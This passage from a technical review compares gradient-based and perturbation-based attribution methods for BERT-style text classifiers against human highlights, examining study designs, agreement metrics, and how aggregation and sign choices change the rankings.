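Three of the four authors soon had a tool for the missing comparison, the ferret library. In the ferret paper, Attanasio and colleagues scored several attribution methods for a BERT hate speech classifier against the human highlights in HateXplain, using intersection-over-union, token-level F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The plain gradient ranked first on plausibility and SHAP second. SHAP ranked first on faithfulness.

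This is nearly the reverse of the earlier recommendation, on a closely related task. But the comparison covered only ten posts, all labeled *hate speech*, and its purpose was to demonstrate software. Ten posts are too few to show much. If two methods were equally good, and each had an even chance of doing better on any given post, one of them would still win at least seven of the ten about a third of the time. It would have to win at least nine before chance became an unlikely explanation. The demonstration also left out Sampling-and-Occlusion, so it provides no evidence about one of the two recommended methods.

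The ferret result therefore isn't evidence that gradients are better, though it does show that the group's first comparison with real highlights did not confirm its preference for SHAP.

### Later studies with measured highlights

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) report the clearest later result in favour of a perturbation-based method in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*. They trained BERT-based classifiers for gender stereotypes, hate speech and the sentiment of film reviews. For texts the classifiers got right, three crowd workers per text marked the words that made them think of the label.

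For each attribution method, Jeyaraj and Delany then chose a threshold that gave good agreement with the highlights and counted every word that scored above it as selected. The table shows the average overlap between selected and highlighted words, measured by intersection-over-union. For gender stereotypes, they report separate results for words that at least two annotators marked and words that all three marked.

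| Task | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gender stereotypes, two of three annotators | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Gender stereotypes, all three annotators | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On hate speech, SHAP agrees with human highlights better than Integrated Gradients does, by 0.11. The data came from a white supremacist forum. About 400 posts had usable highlights, so the gap is probably too large to be chance, although Jeyaraj and Delany give no margins of error. The result is real support for SHAP because the study used independent annotators and a numerical measure.

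The evidence favours SHAP on hate speech rather than perturbation-based methods in general. LIME, which is also perturbation-based, comes last on hate speech and is behind Integrated Gradients in every row. SHAP's lead also shrinks or disappears on the other tasks. On gender stereotypes, SHAP is only 0.01 ahead of Integrated Gradients by the looser standard, which is unsurprising because the two methods selected almost the same words (95% overlap). By the stricter standard, Integrated Gradients has more than twice SHAP's agreement with the annotators. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients is slightly ahead, but all the methods agree so poorly with the annotators that the order hardly matters.

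The subject of hate speech does not seem to explain SHAP's success either, because Talukdar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did clearly better than SHAP on HateXplain.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also reports a perturbation-based method that beats Integrated Gradients, but it is a new kind of method. It has a large language model fill the gaps that ordinary LIME leaves in the text, so the classifier always receives fluent text. Half of the fillings are meant to preserve the predicted label, and the other half are meant to push the classifier toward a different one. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model, as ordinary LIME does.

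Mihaila and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT classifiers on 150 texts that people had highlighted, fifty each from SST-2 (short film-review sentences), HateXplain, and CoLA (where the task is to recognise ungrammatical sentences). Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted word. Random scores give 0.5.

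| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |

LIME-LLM leads on all three datasets, but there are good reasons to doubt that this shows an advantage for perturbation. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.016 on SST-2 and about 0.05 on the others, which is small for sets of 50 texts. The lead also depends on the language model that writes the fillings. The table's results use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM falls behind Integrated Gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain. Integrated Gradients also leads on those two datasets, even against the Claude version, when the measure is the area under the precision-recall curve.

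A more basic problem is that the language model may itself influence which words are marked as important. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned its instructions on examples with highlights, some from people and some from a language model. A language model can identify "terrible" as a reason to call a review negative, regardless of how the classifier uses the word. Some of the agreement with people could therefore come from the language model rather than the classifier that the method is supposed to explain.

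The scores for ordinary LIME look like an error. A method that had learned nothing about the classifier would score about 0.5, so LIME's 0.255 on CoLA means that it systematically ranks the highlighted words low. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than every method in the table. One possible cause is that LIME explained the same class for every text. On CoLA, where all the test sentences are ungrammatical, explaining the class *grammatical* would reverse the ranking. On SST-2, where half the texts are positive, a fixed class would be wrong half the time and give a score close to 0.5, which matches the reported result. The reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are therefore probably much too large.

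Among the established methods in this study, Integrated Gradients does best overall. It is well ahead of Partition SHAP on SST-2 and HateXplain, and the two are level on CoLA. On balance, the results favor gradient-based methods over ordinary perturbation methods.

### Studies that asked people for their opinion

Researchers can also ask people what they think of the explanations, which is closer to what Attanasio and colleagues did. Böck and colleagues used a BERT classifier that detects counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hateful posts. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc, which builds on the classifier's internal attention weights.

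Participants rated explanations of five comments on a scale from 1 to 5. LIME received the highest average rating on all five criteria: understandability, sufficiency, trustworthiness, satisfaction and helpfulness. Its averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.4, and Integrated Gradients' from 2.5 to 3.0. The difference was statistically significant for every criterion except satisfaction, though two of the four significant p-values were 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

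In another task, participants guessed the classifier's decision on five other comments. Integrated Gradients made their guesses slightly more accurate than LIME did, by 2.9%, but left them less confident. The way the methods were displayed could explain the conflicting results. Böck and colleagues showed all the methods in the same colours for the guessing task but used each method's original display for the ratings, so people may have preferred LIME partly because of how it looked.

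A study of misogyny detection conflicts more directly with the finding of Attanasio and colleagues. In *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, ten participants assessed three explanation techniques for a classifier of texts that mix Hindi and English. Integrated Gradients was the most consistent and plausible. Ten participants are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes it less likely that Integrated Gradients is generally unsuitable for misogyny detection.

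### The two designs side by side

The studies of 2020 and 2022 differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Atanasova and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 |
| Task | Relation between two sentences; sentiment of film reviews and tweets | Misogyny in tweets |
| Language | English | English and Italian |
| Classifiers | 45 (BERT, CNN and LSTM) | 2 (both BERT) |
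| Gradient-based methods | Plain gradient, input × gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation-based methods | Occlusion, Shapley sampling, LIME | Partition SHAP, Sampling-and-Occlusion |
| Aggregation | Mean and L2 norm, tested separately | Mean |
| Class explained | Correct label | Always *misogynous* |
| Human reference | Annotators' highlights | The authors' own expectations |
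| Texts | 12,771 test texts | 7 printed examples |
| Measure of agreement | MAP | None |

Only the plain gradient appears in both studies in the same basic form. The two studies approximate Shapley values differently, and the 2022 paper's weakest method, Integrated Gradients, has no counterpart in the 2020 study. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which covers the same six methods as the 2020 study, explains that it includes the plain gradient because many other gradient-based methods build on it.

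## The finding that neither kind agrees better as a whole

Some rankings do not divide by kind of method. Kamp and colleagues, who pointed out the conflict between the 2020 and 2022 studies, got such a ranking on e-SNLI. SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient agreed best with human highlights, while Integrated Gradients and input × gradient came last.

### Six methods on one classifier

Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ten times from different random starting points. They explained only one of the ten classifiers, choosing the one whose attribution scores differed least from those of the other nine. The average difference was 0.00595 for the chosen classifier and 0.00628 for the least typical one, so none of the ten was an outlier. The chosen classifier had an F1 of 0.89. Because they explained only one classifier, we can't tell how much the agreement with people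 would vary between training runs.

The two perturbation-based methods were Partition SHAP and LIME. The four gradient-based methods were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input embeddings. The name "Integrated Gradient" is a little misleading for the version without this multiplication, because the standard definition already multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. The version that Kamp and colleagues call "Integrated Gradient × Input" is closer to the standard method, and identical to it if the baseline is all zeros.

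Kamp and colleagues compared each method's top-$k$ tokens with the tokens that annotators highlighted most often, for several values of $k$. Integrated Gradients (without multiplying by the input) and input × gradient agreed least with the annotators, and Integrated Gradients × input had the next-lowest agreement. A follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), restates these results.

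The order at the top is less clear, because the 2023 paper describes it in three ways. In the abstract, Kamp and colleagues put the plain gradient in the leading group with the perturbation-based methods. In the results section, they first write that the two perturbation-based methods agree with people better than the gradient-based ones do, then in the next sentence that the plain gradient agrees better than the perturbation-based methods do. The safest reading is that these three methods were close together and ahead of the other three.

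Kamp and colleagues saw this as partial support for both sides, since SHAP and LIME beat most gradient-based methods but did not clearly beat the plain gradient. The support is weak in both cases, because input × gradient ranks near the bottom here but was the best method on BERT for Atanasova and colleagues, and the plain gradient does well here even though Attanasio and colleagues had criticized it. The result also contradicts a 2021 study by Ding and Koehn, who found Integrated Gradients more plausible than the plain gradient, although they tested lexical agreement instead of using highlights.

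### What agreement@k measures

Kamp and colleagues introduced their own measure, agreement@k. It starts from the relevance $r(w_i)$ of each token, which is the share of the compared top-k lists that contain the token. Agreement is the average relevance of all tokens that appear in at least one list:

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_i r(w_i)}{\big|\{i : r(w_i) > 0\}\big|}$$

Tokens that appear in no list do not count. Otherwise two methods would get credit for jointly ignoring most of the text.

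Suppose two methods each choose $k$ tokens and have $o$ of them in common. The $o$ shared tokens have a relevance of 1. The other $2(k-o)$ tokens appear in only one list, so each has a relevance of ½. The relevances add up to $o + (k-o) = k$, and the lists contain $2k-o$ different tokens in total. Therefore

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k-o}.$$

With $k = 4$, the agreement between two methods is 0.50 if they share no tokens, 0.57 if they share one, 0.67 for two, 0.80 for three and 1 for four. Kamp and colleagues state in the 2024 follow-up that 0.5 means perfect disagreement, though it is easy to mistake for moderate agreement.

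For two lists, the measure is a rescaled version of the intersection-over-union:

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}{2}$$

This also holds if the lists differ in length. A gap of 0.05 in agreement@k is therefore a gap of 0.10 in overlap, so results look more alike on the agreement@k scale than on the usual overlap scale.

Chance raises the scores a little further. In a simulation for the follow-up, Kamp and colleagues found that two random selections, each covering 16% of the tokens (four tokens in an average text), have an agreement of 0.54. The chance level rises with $k$ and reaches 1 once both lists contain the whole text. Agreement with people also generally rose with $k$ in the 2023 study, and some of that rise comes from the higher chance level.

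Kamp and colleagues also handle the human highlights in an unusual way, treating the three annotators together as one more attribution method. A token's score is the share of annotators who marked it (0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1), and the human list holds the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. MAP only separates highlighted words from the rest, but this scoring gives priority to words that all three annotators marked, which makes sense if those words are the clearest reasons.

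However, four possible scores produce many ties, which Kamp and colleagues broke at random. If the annotators marked only two words between them and $k$ is 4, the human list has to include two words that nobody marked, and no attribution method can predict which ones. The random choices affect all methods, so they are more likely to hide differences than to create them.

The annotation had no label for punctuation, and Kamp and colleagues gave every punctuation mark a human score of zero. A method that often selects full stops therefore agrees less with people almost automatically.

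### Letting the number of words vary

Kamp and colleagues found that perturbation-based methods matched human highlights better at small values of $k$, whereas gradient-based methods needed larger values to do about as well. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) also reports that plausibility varies with the rule for selecting words, as well as with the dataset.

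To avoid fixing $k$ in advance, Kamp and colleagues proposed a dynamic $k$, which depends on both the method and the text. Their procedure reads the scores in the order of the words and selects each token that meets two conditions:

- Its score is higher than the scores of the tokens directly before and after it.
- Its score is higher than the mean score for the text.

For example, the Occlusion scores for "The film is not dull" are −0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.70 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.22. "Film" scores higher than both its neighbours but far below the mean. "Not" scores higher than both its neighbours and the mean. "Dull" scores above the mean but lower than "not", so the procedure selects only "not".

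The idea is that neighbouring tokens with high scores often belong to one signal, which needs only one representative. This suits readers who want a short explanation, but it fits human highlights less well because people tend to mark whole phrases, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge. They also refer to "detected human peaks", which suggests that they applied the same procedure to the annotators' scores. If all three annotators mark both "not" and "dull", the two words have equal scores, and the random tie-breaking decides which one represents the phrase.

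Kamp and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the advantage of SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient disappears with dynamic $k$, mainly because Integrated Gradients and input × gradient improve. If they are right, part of the dispute would come from forcing every method to select the same number of words, but the evidence for this is weak.

The paper's table of gains adds up the agreement between methods, not their agreement with people. Compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, dynamic $k$ raises this sum by 0.02 for input × gradient and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. The gains are 0.10 and 0.01 against a fixed $k$ of 1, and 0.08 and 0.04 against a fixed $k$ of 2. There are no gains against a fixed $k$ above 5.

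In the follow-up, Kamp and colleagues report improvements of 0.00 to 0.02 for individual pairs of methods and call them marginal. Chance could produce gains of this size. With dynamic $k$, Integrated Gradients selects about seven tokens per text and most other methods select about five. In a text of 24 tokens, random lists of seven and five tokens have an expected agreement of 0.57, compared with 0.55 for two random lists of four.

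In the 2024 follow-up, Kamp and colleagues used the same classifier and tested this directly. They shuffled each method's scores within every text and measured how well the original scores agreed with the shuffled ones. A useful method should agree better with other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

| Method | Tokens selected by dynamic k | Agreement with its own shuffled scores | Agreement with other methods, lowest to highest |
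|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Input × gradient | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 |

Integrated Gradients fails the test with every other method, and input × gradient barely passes with the method it agrees with most. Kamp and colleagues call both methods unreliable. SHAP and LIME, by contrast, agree strongly with each other (0.78), so dynamic $k$ clearly does not remove the differences between the six methods.

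The number of tokens each method selects may explain this. Annotators marked four tokens on average, and SHAP selects close to that number, but Integrated Gradients selects almost twice as many. Random scores would produce about as many as Integrated Gradients. A random score has a one-in-three chance of being higher than both its neighbours, and the highest of three random scores is above the median seven times out of eight, so about 29% of tokens would qualify, or seven in a text of 24. Seven peaks are therefore not evidence of seven separate reasons, although this does not prove that the scores are noise.

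Kamp and colleagues later improved the procedure by requiring a peak to exceed the mean of the positive scores only. Integrated Gradients and input × gradient then select about 3.5 tokens each, close to the human average. The gap between methods is larger under this rule. The two gradient methods' best agreement with any other method is 0.58, while SHAP and LIME reach 0.81 with each other.

Agreement with people hardly seems to change either. When Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead of tokens, switching from a fixed $k$ of 4 to dynamic $k$ changed the agreement between methods and people by at most 0.01. They claim less in the conclusion of the 2023 paper than in its abstract, saying only that dynamic $k$ gives plausibility comparable to setting $k$ to the human average. This helps when no human highlights are available to choose $k$, but it doesn't make the attribution methods equal,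 and the ranking at fixed $k$ is more trustworthy.

### Different words from the same phrase

The 2024 follow-up also offers an explanation for the ranking. Kamp and colleagues looked at what kinds of word each method ranked in its top four. For Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients × input, about 10% of these were punctuation, and the shares of nouns, verbs and other word classes also differed from those in the human highlights. The shares for SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient were much closer to the human ones. The methods fall into the same two groups when ranked by agreement.

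Kamp and colleagues tested the differences for stop words (common words such as "the"), punctuation and parts of speech. Of the 36 comparisons between the two groups, 25 were statistically significant, while no comparison within a group was. The split is probably even more certain than this. Each method chose four tokens from each of nearly 10,000 texts, about 39,000 in all, which is enough to make even tiny differences significant. Because many differences were not significant, Kamp and colleagues probably ran the tests on percentages rather than on the full counts.

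Noun phrases of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", show the pattern most clearly. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 of these phrases in which both the plain gradient and input × gradient had selected at least one word. The plain gradient chose the noun in 99% of them. Input × gradient chose the determiner in almost half of the cases where the plain gradient chose the noun. Both methods pick out the same phrase, but an annotator is much more likely to mark "ships" than "the", so part of input × gradient's poor agreement with people may come from selecting the word next to the one they highlighted.

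If that were the main problem, the methods should agree more when whole phrases are compared. Kamp and colleagues used software to divide each text into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if a method had chosen any token in it. With dynamic $k$, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. The chance levels they used for comparison were 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so agreement looks clearly better for phrases.

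However, these chance levels are for a fixed $k$ of 4, and dynamic $k$ selects more tokens. The shuffled scores are a fairer comparison because they also use dynamic $k$. They average 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods are only 0.03 above chance for both. Phrases are easier to agree on by chance, but there is little evidence that the methods agree more beyond chance on phrases than on tokens.

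The preference for punctuation probably comes from the methods themselves. In e-SNLI, nearly every text is a pair of sentences that each end in a full stop, so the classifier learns nothing about the label from full stops. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested such preferences under stricter conditions by training classifiers on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. In one of the three datasets, the sequences contained only full stops and commas. The classifiers performed at chance level, as they should, so no token or position should have consistently ranked highest.

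The attribution methods still had systematic biases. On ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, the plain gradient gave its highest score to the first token far too often. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Both methods explained the same classifiers, so the classifiers alone cannot account for the difference. A classifier trained on random labels is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that a method's biases can influence which words it selects. When those biases resemble what annotators mark, the method agrees more with people without revealing more about the classifier.

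Kamp, Bakker and Blok also suggest that the 2020 and 2022 studies conflict because their tasks differ, though their experiments do not test this. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models*, Kamp concludes more broadly that methodological choices, including the evaluation metric, affect how reliable attribution methods are.

### A mixed ranking behind a verdict for gradients

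Zaman and Belinkov's results seemed to favour gradient-based methods in general, but only when they aggregated with the L2 norm. When they used the mean instead, most of the gradient-based methods fell below Occlusion and Shapley sampling. The table ranks all the versions by their agreement with human highlights on e-SNLI. It also includes a second test on translated texts, which does not involve highlights.

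| Method and aggregation | Kind | MAP on e-SNLI | Correlation across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | gradient | 0.653 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient, mean | gradient | 0.653 | 0.57 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | gradient | 0.653 | 0.57 |
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | gradient | 0.651 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | gradient | 0.633 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | perturbation | 0.547 | 0.15 |
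| Shapley sampling | perturbation | 0.522 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | gradient | 0.473 | 0.19 |
| Embedding size, L2 norm | neither | 0.437 | 0.70 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | gradient | 0.413 | 0.00 |
| LIME | perturbation | 0.407 | 0.04 |
| Input × gradient, mean | gradient | 0.395 | 0.06 |
| Embedding values, mean | neither | 0.230 | 0.56 |

One version of input × gradient scores among the best of the gradient-based methods, and the other scores the worst. The two are 0.256 apart, more than twice the gap between the best gradient-based method and Occlusion. So Zaman and Belinkov's statement that gradient-based methods usually give more plausible explanations is true only for some versions of those methods.

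The embedding-size method, which Zaman and Belinkov call Activation, ignores the classifier's decision. It scores a word by the length of its embedding or, in the last row of the table, by the average of the embedding's numbers. The length version still agrees with people better than LIME does, and better than the mean versions of two gradient-based methods. This is probably because embedding size helps to separate common function words from rarer content words, which annotators highlight more often. A method can therefore reach a MAP of about 0.44 on e-SNLI without any information about why the classifier chose its label.

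The second test concerns faithfulness. Zaman and Belinkov trained multilingual BERT and XLM-R on English sentence pairs, then computed word scores for English texts and their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. If a classifier treats a text and its translation alike, a faithful method should give high scores to corresponding words. Input × gradient with the L2 norm did best, with an average correlation of 0.72. Using the mean instead of the L2 norm lowered its correlation to 0.06, below both Occlusion and Shapley sampling. But embedding size reached 0.70, so a method can do very well on this test without explaining any decision.

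The multilingual part of the study does not compare methods against human highlights. Zaman and Belinkov created highlights for English with the plain gradient and transferred them to 14 other languages. They then scored the plain gradient against these highlights, with a MAP between 0.54 for Chinese and 0.93 for Thai. The English score is 1 because there the plain gradient is compared with its own output. Annotators checked 30 sentence pairs each in Arabic, Turkish and Russian, and their corrected highlights matched the automatic ones with an F1 of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.85. These figures are evidence of the dataset's quality, but no other attribution method went through the same check.

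With mean aggregation, Zaman and Belinkov's ranking is much like that of Kamp and colleagues. The plain gradient is at the top, Shapley-based scores are in the upper part, and Integrated Gradients and input × gradient are lower down. Only LIME's position differs much. Kamp and colleagues also appear not to have used the L2 norm. In the follow-up, leaving out negative scores changes how many tokens dynamic $k$ selects for Integrated Gradients and input × gradient, but not for the plain gradient. The first two methods must therefore have had negative scores, which an L2 norm cannot produce. Their poor agreement with people in the 2023 study may be due more to how the software combined the derivatives than to the use of gradients.

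## How the settings inside each method change the result

Every attribution method has settings, such as the rule for combining a token's derivatives or the filler that replaces a removed word. These settings could affect the result more than the choice between gradients and perturbation does, and on e-SNLI one of them clearly does.

### The mean and the L2 norm

A gradient-based method gives each token one value for every number in its embedding, $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{id}$, where $d$ is 768 in BERT. Zaman and Belinkov write the two usual ways of turning these values into one score as

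$$\text{mean}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} u_{ik}, \qquad \text{L2}_i = \sqrt{\sum_{k} u_{ik}^2}.$$

Atanasova and colleagues tried both on all their classifiers. The table gives the MAP on BERT.

| Method | e-SNLI, L2 norm | e-SNLI, mean | Movie Reviews, L2 norm | Movie Reviews, mean | Tweets, L2 norm | Tweets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
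| Input × gradient | 0.624 | 0.356 | 0.193 | 0.118 | 0.774 | 0.620 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.615 | 0.340 | 0.189 | 0.109 | 0.726 | 0.589 |

When the mean replaces the L2 norm, input × gradient drops from first place on e-SNLI to below LIME, the weakest perturbation-based method there, at 0.465. Its score falls by 0.268, about three times the lead it had over Occlusion. On the tweets it also falls below all three perturbation-based methods. On Movie Reviews it falls below LIME and Shapley sampling but stays ahead of Occlusion.

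The CNN and LSTM classifiers show much the same effect. Across the nine combinations of dataset and architecture, input × gradient beats every perturbation-based method in seven with the L2 norm but in only one with the mean. Scores generally drop when the mean replaces the L2 norm, except for the CNN on Movie Reviews, where the mean does slightly better (0.121 against 0.113).

This setting hardly affects the plain gradient, whose MAP changes by at most 0.001 in each of the nine combinations. Atanasova and colleagues overlook this when they write that the mean versions of gradient-based methods score close to classifiers with random weights, or even worse. The mean version of the plain gradient scores 0.614 on trained BERT and 0.255 with random weights.

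### Smoothing or cancellation

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But on BERT, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient compute practically the same derivatives, so averaging should affect both equally. Instead, on e-SNLI the plain gradient stays at 0.61 while Guided Backpropagation drops to 0.34.

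A better explanation is that positive and negative values cancel. Suppose token A has derivatives (3, −3, 0.1, 0.1) and token B has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

| Aggregation | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| L2 norm | 4.25 | 1.00 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1.55 | 0.50 |

The mean ranks B first, while the L2 norm and the mean of absolute values both rank A first. The two means differ only in how they treat signs, so the order reverses because positive and negative values cancel in the ordinary mean. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) calls this risk "signal cancellation" and illustrates it with the values (−1, 1, 0, 0), which have the same mean as four zeros.

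The problem would not affect the plain gradient if the software removed the signs before averaging. Captum, a widely used library for computing attributions, does this by default, returning the absolute value of every derivative for the plain gradient, but it keeps the signs for Guided Backpropagation. Running both methods on BERT with the default settings would give nearly identical results with the L2 norm and very different ones with the mean.

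This is an inference about the 2020 study, because Atanasova and colleagues do not mention absolute values when they describe the plain gradient. The evidence for it is good, though, because Zaman and Belinkov include the absolute value in their definition and get the same pattern on e-SNLI. With the mean, the plain gradient keeps its score, while Guided Backpropagation drops sharply.

The CNN contains ReLU functions, so Guided Backpropagation should change its gradients, yet with the L2 norm the two methods again differ by at most 0.001. According to Captum's documentation, its Guided Backpropagation only works if the network contains ReLU as a separate module. If the code calls ReLU as a plain function, the library leaves the gradient unchanged. That may have happened here, in which case "Guided Backpropagation" in the study was the plain gradient with its signs, for the CNN as well as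 for BERT.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* provides further evidence against smoothing, though from a test of faithfulness. In it, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) computed gradients for T5, a language model that produces its answers as text. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens with the highest scores, retrained the model on the masked texts, and measured how far its performance fell. A larger fall means that the masked tokens were more important. The L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values, did better than the plain sum. The L1 norm ranks tokens in the same order as the mean of absolute values, so averaging did no harm once the signs were removed. Multiplying by the input made little difference.

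The signed mean of a plain gradient can also be expected to match human highlights poorly. The sum of a token's derivatives shows how the output would change if all 768 numbers in its embedding rose by the same small amount, and no word replacement corresponds to that change. As expected, Guided Backpropagation with the mean is close to chance on the tweets with BERT (0.589, against 0.573 for random scores) and below chance on all three datasets with the CNN.

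Papers do not always make clear which version they used. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) sums the signed derivatives and reports that its "Vanilla Gradients" did much worse than the other methods on faithfulness. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to get one score per word from the gradient: the L2 norm, the sum, and the dot product with the embedding. The last is the same as summed input × gradient, so the same calculation can appear as a separate method in one paper and as an aggregation setting in another.

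### Input × gradient as an estimate of Occlusion

The sign has a clear meaning for input × gradient. Captum's *attribution algorithms* describes the gradient as the set of coefficients in a linear approximation of the network around the input. With that approximation, one can estimate the output after replacing token $i$ with a zero embedding. The embedding changes from $e_i$ to 0, a step of $-e_i$, so

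$$f(x_{-i};\, 0_i) \approx f(x) - \sum_k e_{ik}\, g_{ik}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i};\, 0_i) \approx \sum_k e_{ik}\, g_{ik}.$$

Input × gradient summed over the embedding approximates the Occlusion score. Taking the mean instead divides every score by 768, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Mean-aggregated input × gradient is therefore a fast estimate of Occlusion, even though it counts as a gradient-based method and Occlusion as a perturbation-based one.

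If the filler has embedding $b$ instead of zero, the estimate becomes $\sum_k (e_{ik} - b_k)\, g_{ik}$. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but the L2 norm does not match the change in output. Suppose the values for tokens A and B above are input × gradient values from a linear classifier. Removing A would lower the output by 0.2 and removing B would lower it by 2, but the L2 norm scores A more than four times as high as B.

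The version of input × gradient that best matches human highlights can badly misestimate the effect of removing a word, because it measures how strongly the output responds to the individual numbers in the word's embedding, even when those responses offset each other.

The estimate seems poor on BERT. On e-SNLI, input × gradient with the mean has a MAP of 0.356, whereas Occlusion has 0.537. The two are closer on the CNN (0.435 and 0.487) and about equal on the LSTM (0.364 and 0.358). BERT being less linear than the other two models between a word and the filler would explain this pattern, but two methods can have similar MAPs without ranking the same words highly. On the tweets, however, the LSTM has the widest gap of the three.

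Poor estimation can't be the only explanation, though. In the faithfulness test by Atanasova and colleagues, where lower is better, input × gradient on BERT and e-SNLI scores 57.0 with the mean and 37.1 with the L2 norm. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one word exactly, yet it scores 55.2, barely better than the 56.1 for random attributions. Even the exact effects of single removals poorly predict what happens to BERT when many words are removed at once.

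### Sign as a competing explanation

Whether a score has a sign depends on the aggregation as well as on the kind of method.

| | Gradient-based | Perturbation-based |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients with the mean or sum; Guided Backpropagation with the mean | Occlusion, Shapley sampling, SHAP, LIME, Sampling-and-Occlusion |
| Unsigned | Plain gradient with absolute values; any gradient-based method with the L2 norm | Absolute values of any of the above |

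The evidence for gradients on e-SNLI comes from comparing unsigned gradient-based scores with signed perturbation-based ones. When both kinds have signs, perturbation-based scores usually match human highlights better on the same classifiers and texts. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, input × gradient with the mean does worse than all three perturbation-based methods for BERT on e-SNLI and the tweets. In Zaman and Belinkov's study, Integrated Gradients with the mean does worse than Occlusion and Shapley sampling but better than LIME.

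Neither study reports results for absolute Occlusion or Shapley scores, so the lower right cell of the table has no data. If absolute Occlusion scores matched human highlights as well as the plain gradient does, the advantage of gradients on e-SNLI would come from ignoring the sign. Otherwise, something about gradients themselves would have to explain it.

Signs cannot explain every difference. Kamp and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME, both signed, agree with people about as well as the plain gradient does. On their classifier, every pair of methods that included Integrated Gradients or input × gradient had low agreement, even when both methods were gradient-based. This contradicts a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, in which gradient-based methods agreed with each other more than perturbation-based ones did.

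### When the sign helps and when it hurts

Signed scores help when a text contains evidence for both labels and annotators mark only the evidence for one. In the negative review "Great cast, dull film", an annotator would mark "dull". A signed method that explains the label *negative* should score "dull" highly and put "Great" last, because "Great" counts against the label. An unsigned method may rank "Great" first, because it strongly affects the classifier's output. If "dull" came second, the average precision would be 0.5 instead of 1.

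Keeping the sign of each score lowers agreement with human highlights when annotators mark a word whose own score is negative. In "The film is not dull", Sampling-and-Occlusion would probably give "dull" a negative score, although "not dull" is the reason for the positive label. If annotators mark both words, and "not" ranks first and "dull" last, the average precision is 0.7. In a text of 20 words, it would be 0.55. If words were ranked by absolute score instead, "dull" could move up to second place, which would raise the average precision to 1. A strongly negative score lowers average precision more than a score of zero because it ranks the word below all the irrelevant ones.

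This could happen often in e-SNLI, in pairs where the first sentence implies the second, such as "A man plays a guitar outside" and "A man plays an instrument". Annotators may well mark "instrument". But a second sentence with fewer details claims less, so the first is more likely to imply it. A classifier that has learned this could become more confident when Occlusion removes "instrument", which would give the word a negative score.

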